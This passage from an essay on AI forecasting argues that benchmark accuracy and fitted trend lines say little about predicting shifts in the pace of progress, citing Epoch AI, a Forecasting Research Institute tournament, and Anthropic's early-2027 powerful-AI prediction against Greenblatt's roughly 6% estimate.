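A good record on benchmarks is also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a change in the rate of progress. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year for nine years and by 28 in the tenth. A forecaster who always predicts 14 will be right for nine years and wrong in the tenth, the only year that bears on compounding. Someone who predicts an acceleration every year will be right only in the tenth, so neither record shows an ability to tell when the change will come.

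Fitted curves have the same limit. In Epoch AI's tests, fitting a separate trend line to reasoning models gave the best predictions on most measures. Nobody could have fitted that line before such models existed, so the method could measure the change but not predict it. The public index has had one clear change in slope since 2021, so there is only one case on which to judge forecasters. Most tournament participants gave little weight to the kind of progress that followed it.

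Short-term accuracy doesn't identify whose long-term views to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of the long-run risks to humanity. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and may show whether accuracy over five to eight years is more informative.

Some bolder forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", which would exceed the most capable people across many fields and work alone for weeks, will arrive by early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. If it doesn't arrive by then, that will be evidence against Anthropic's forecast but only weak evidence for Greenblatt's, because someone who gave it a 1% or 30% chance would also have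 thought it unlikely.
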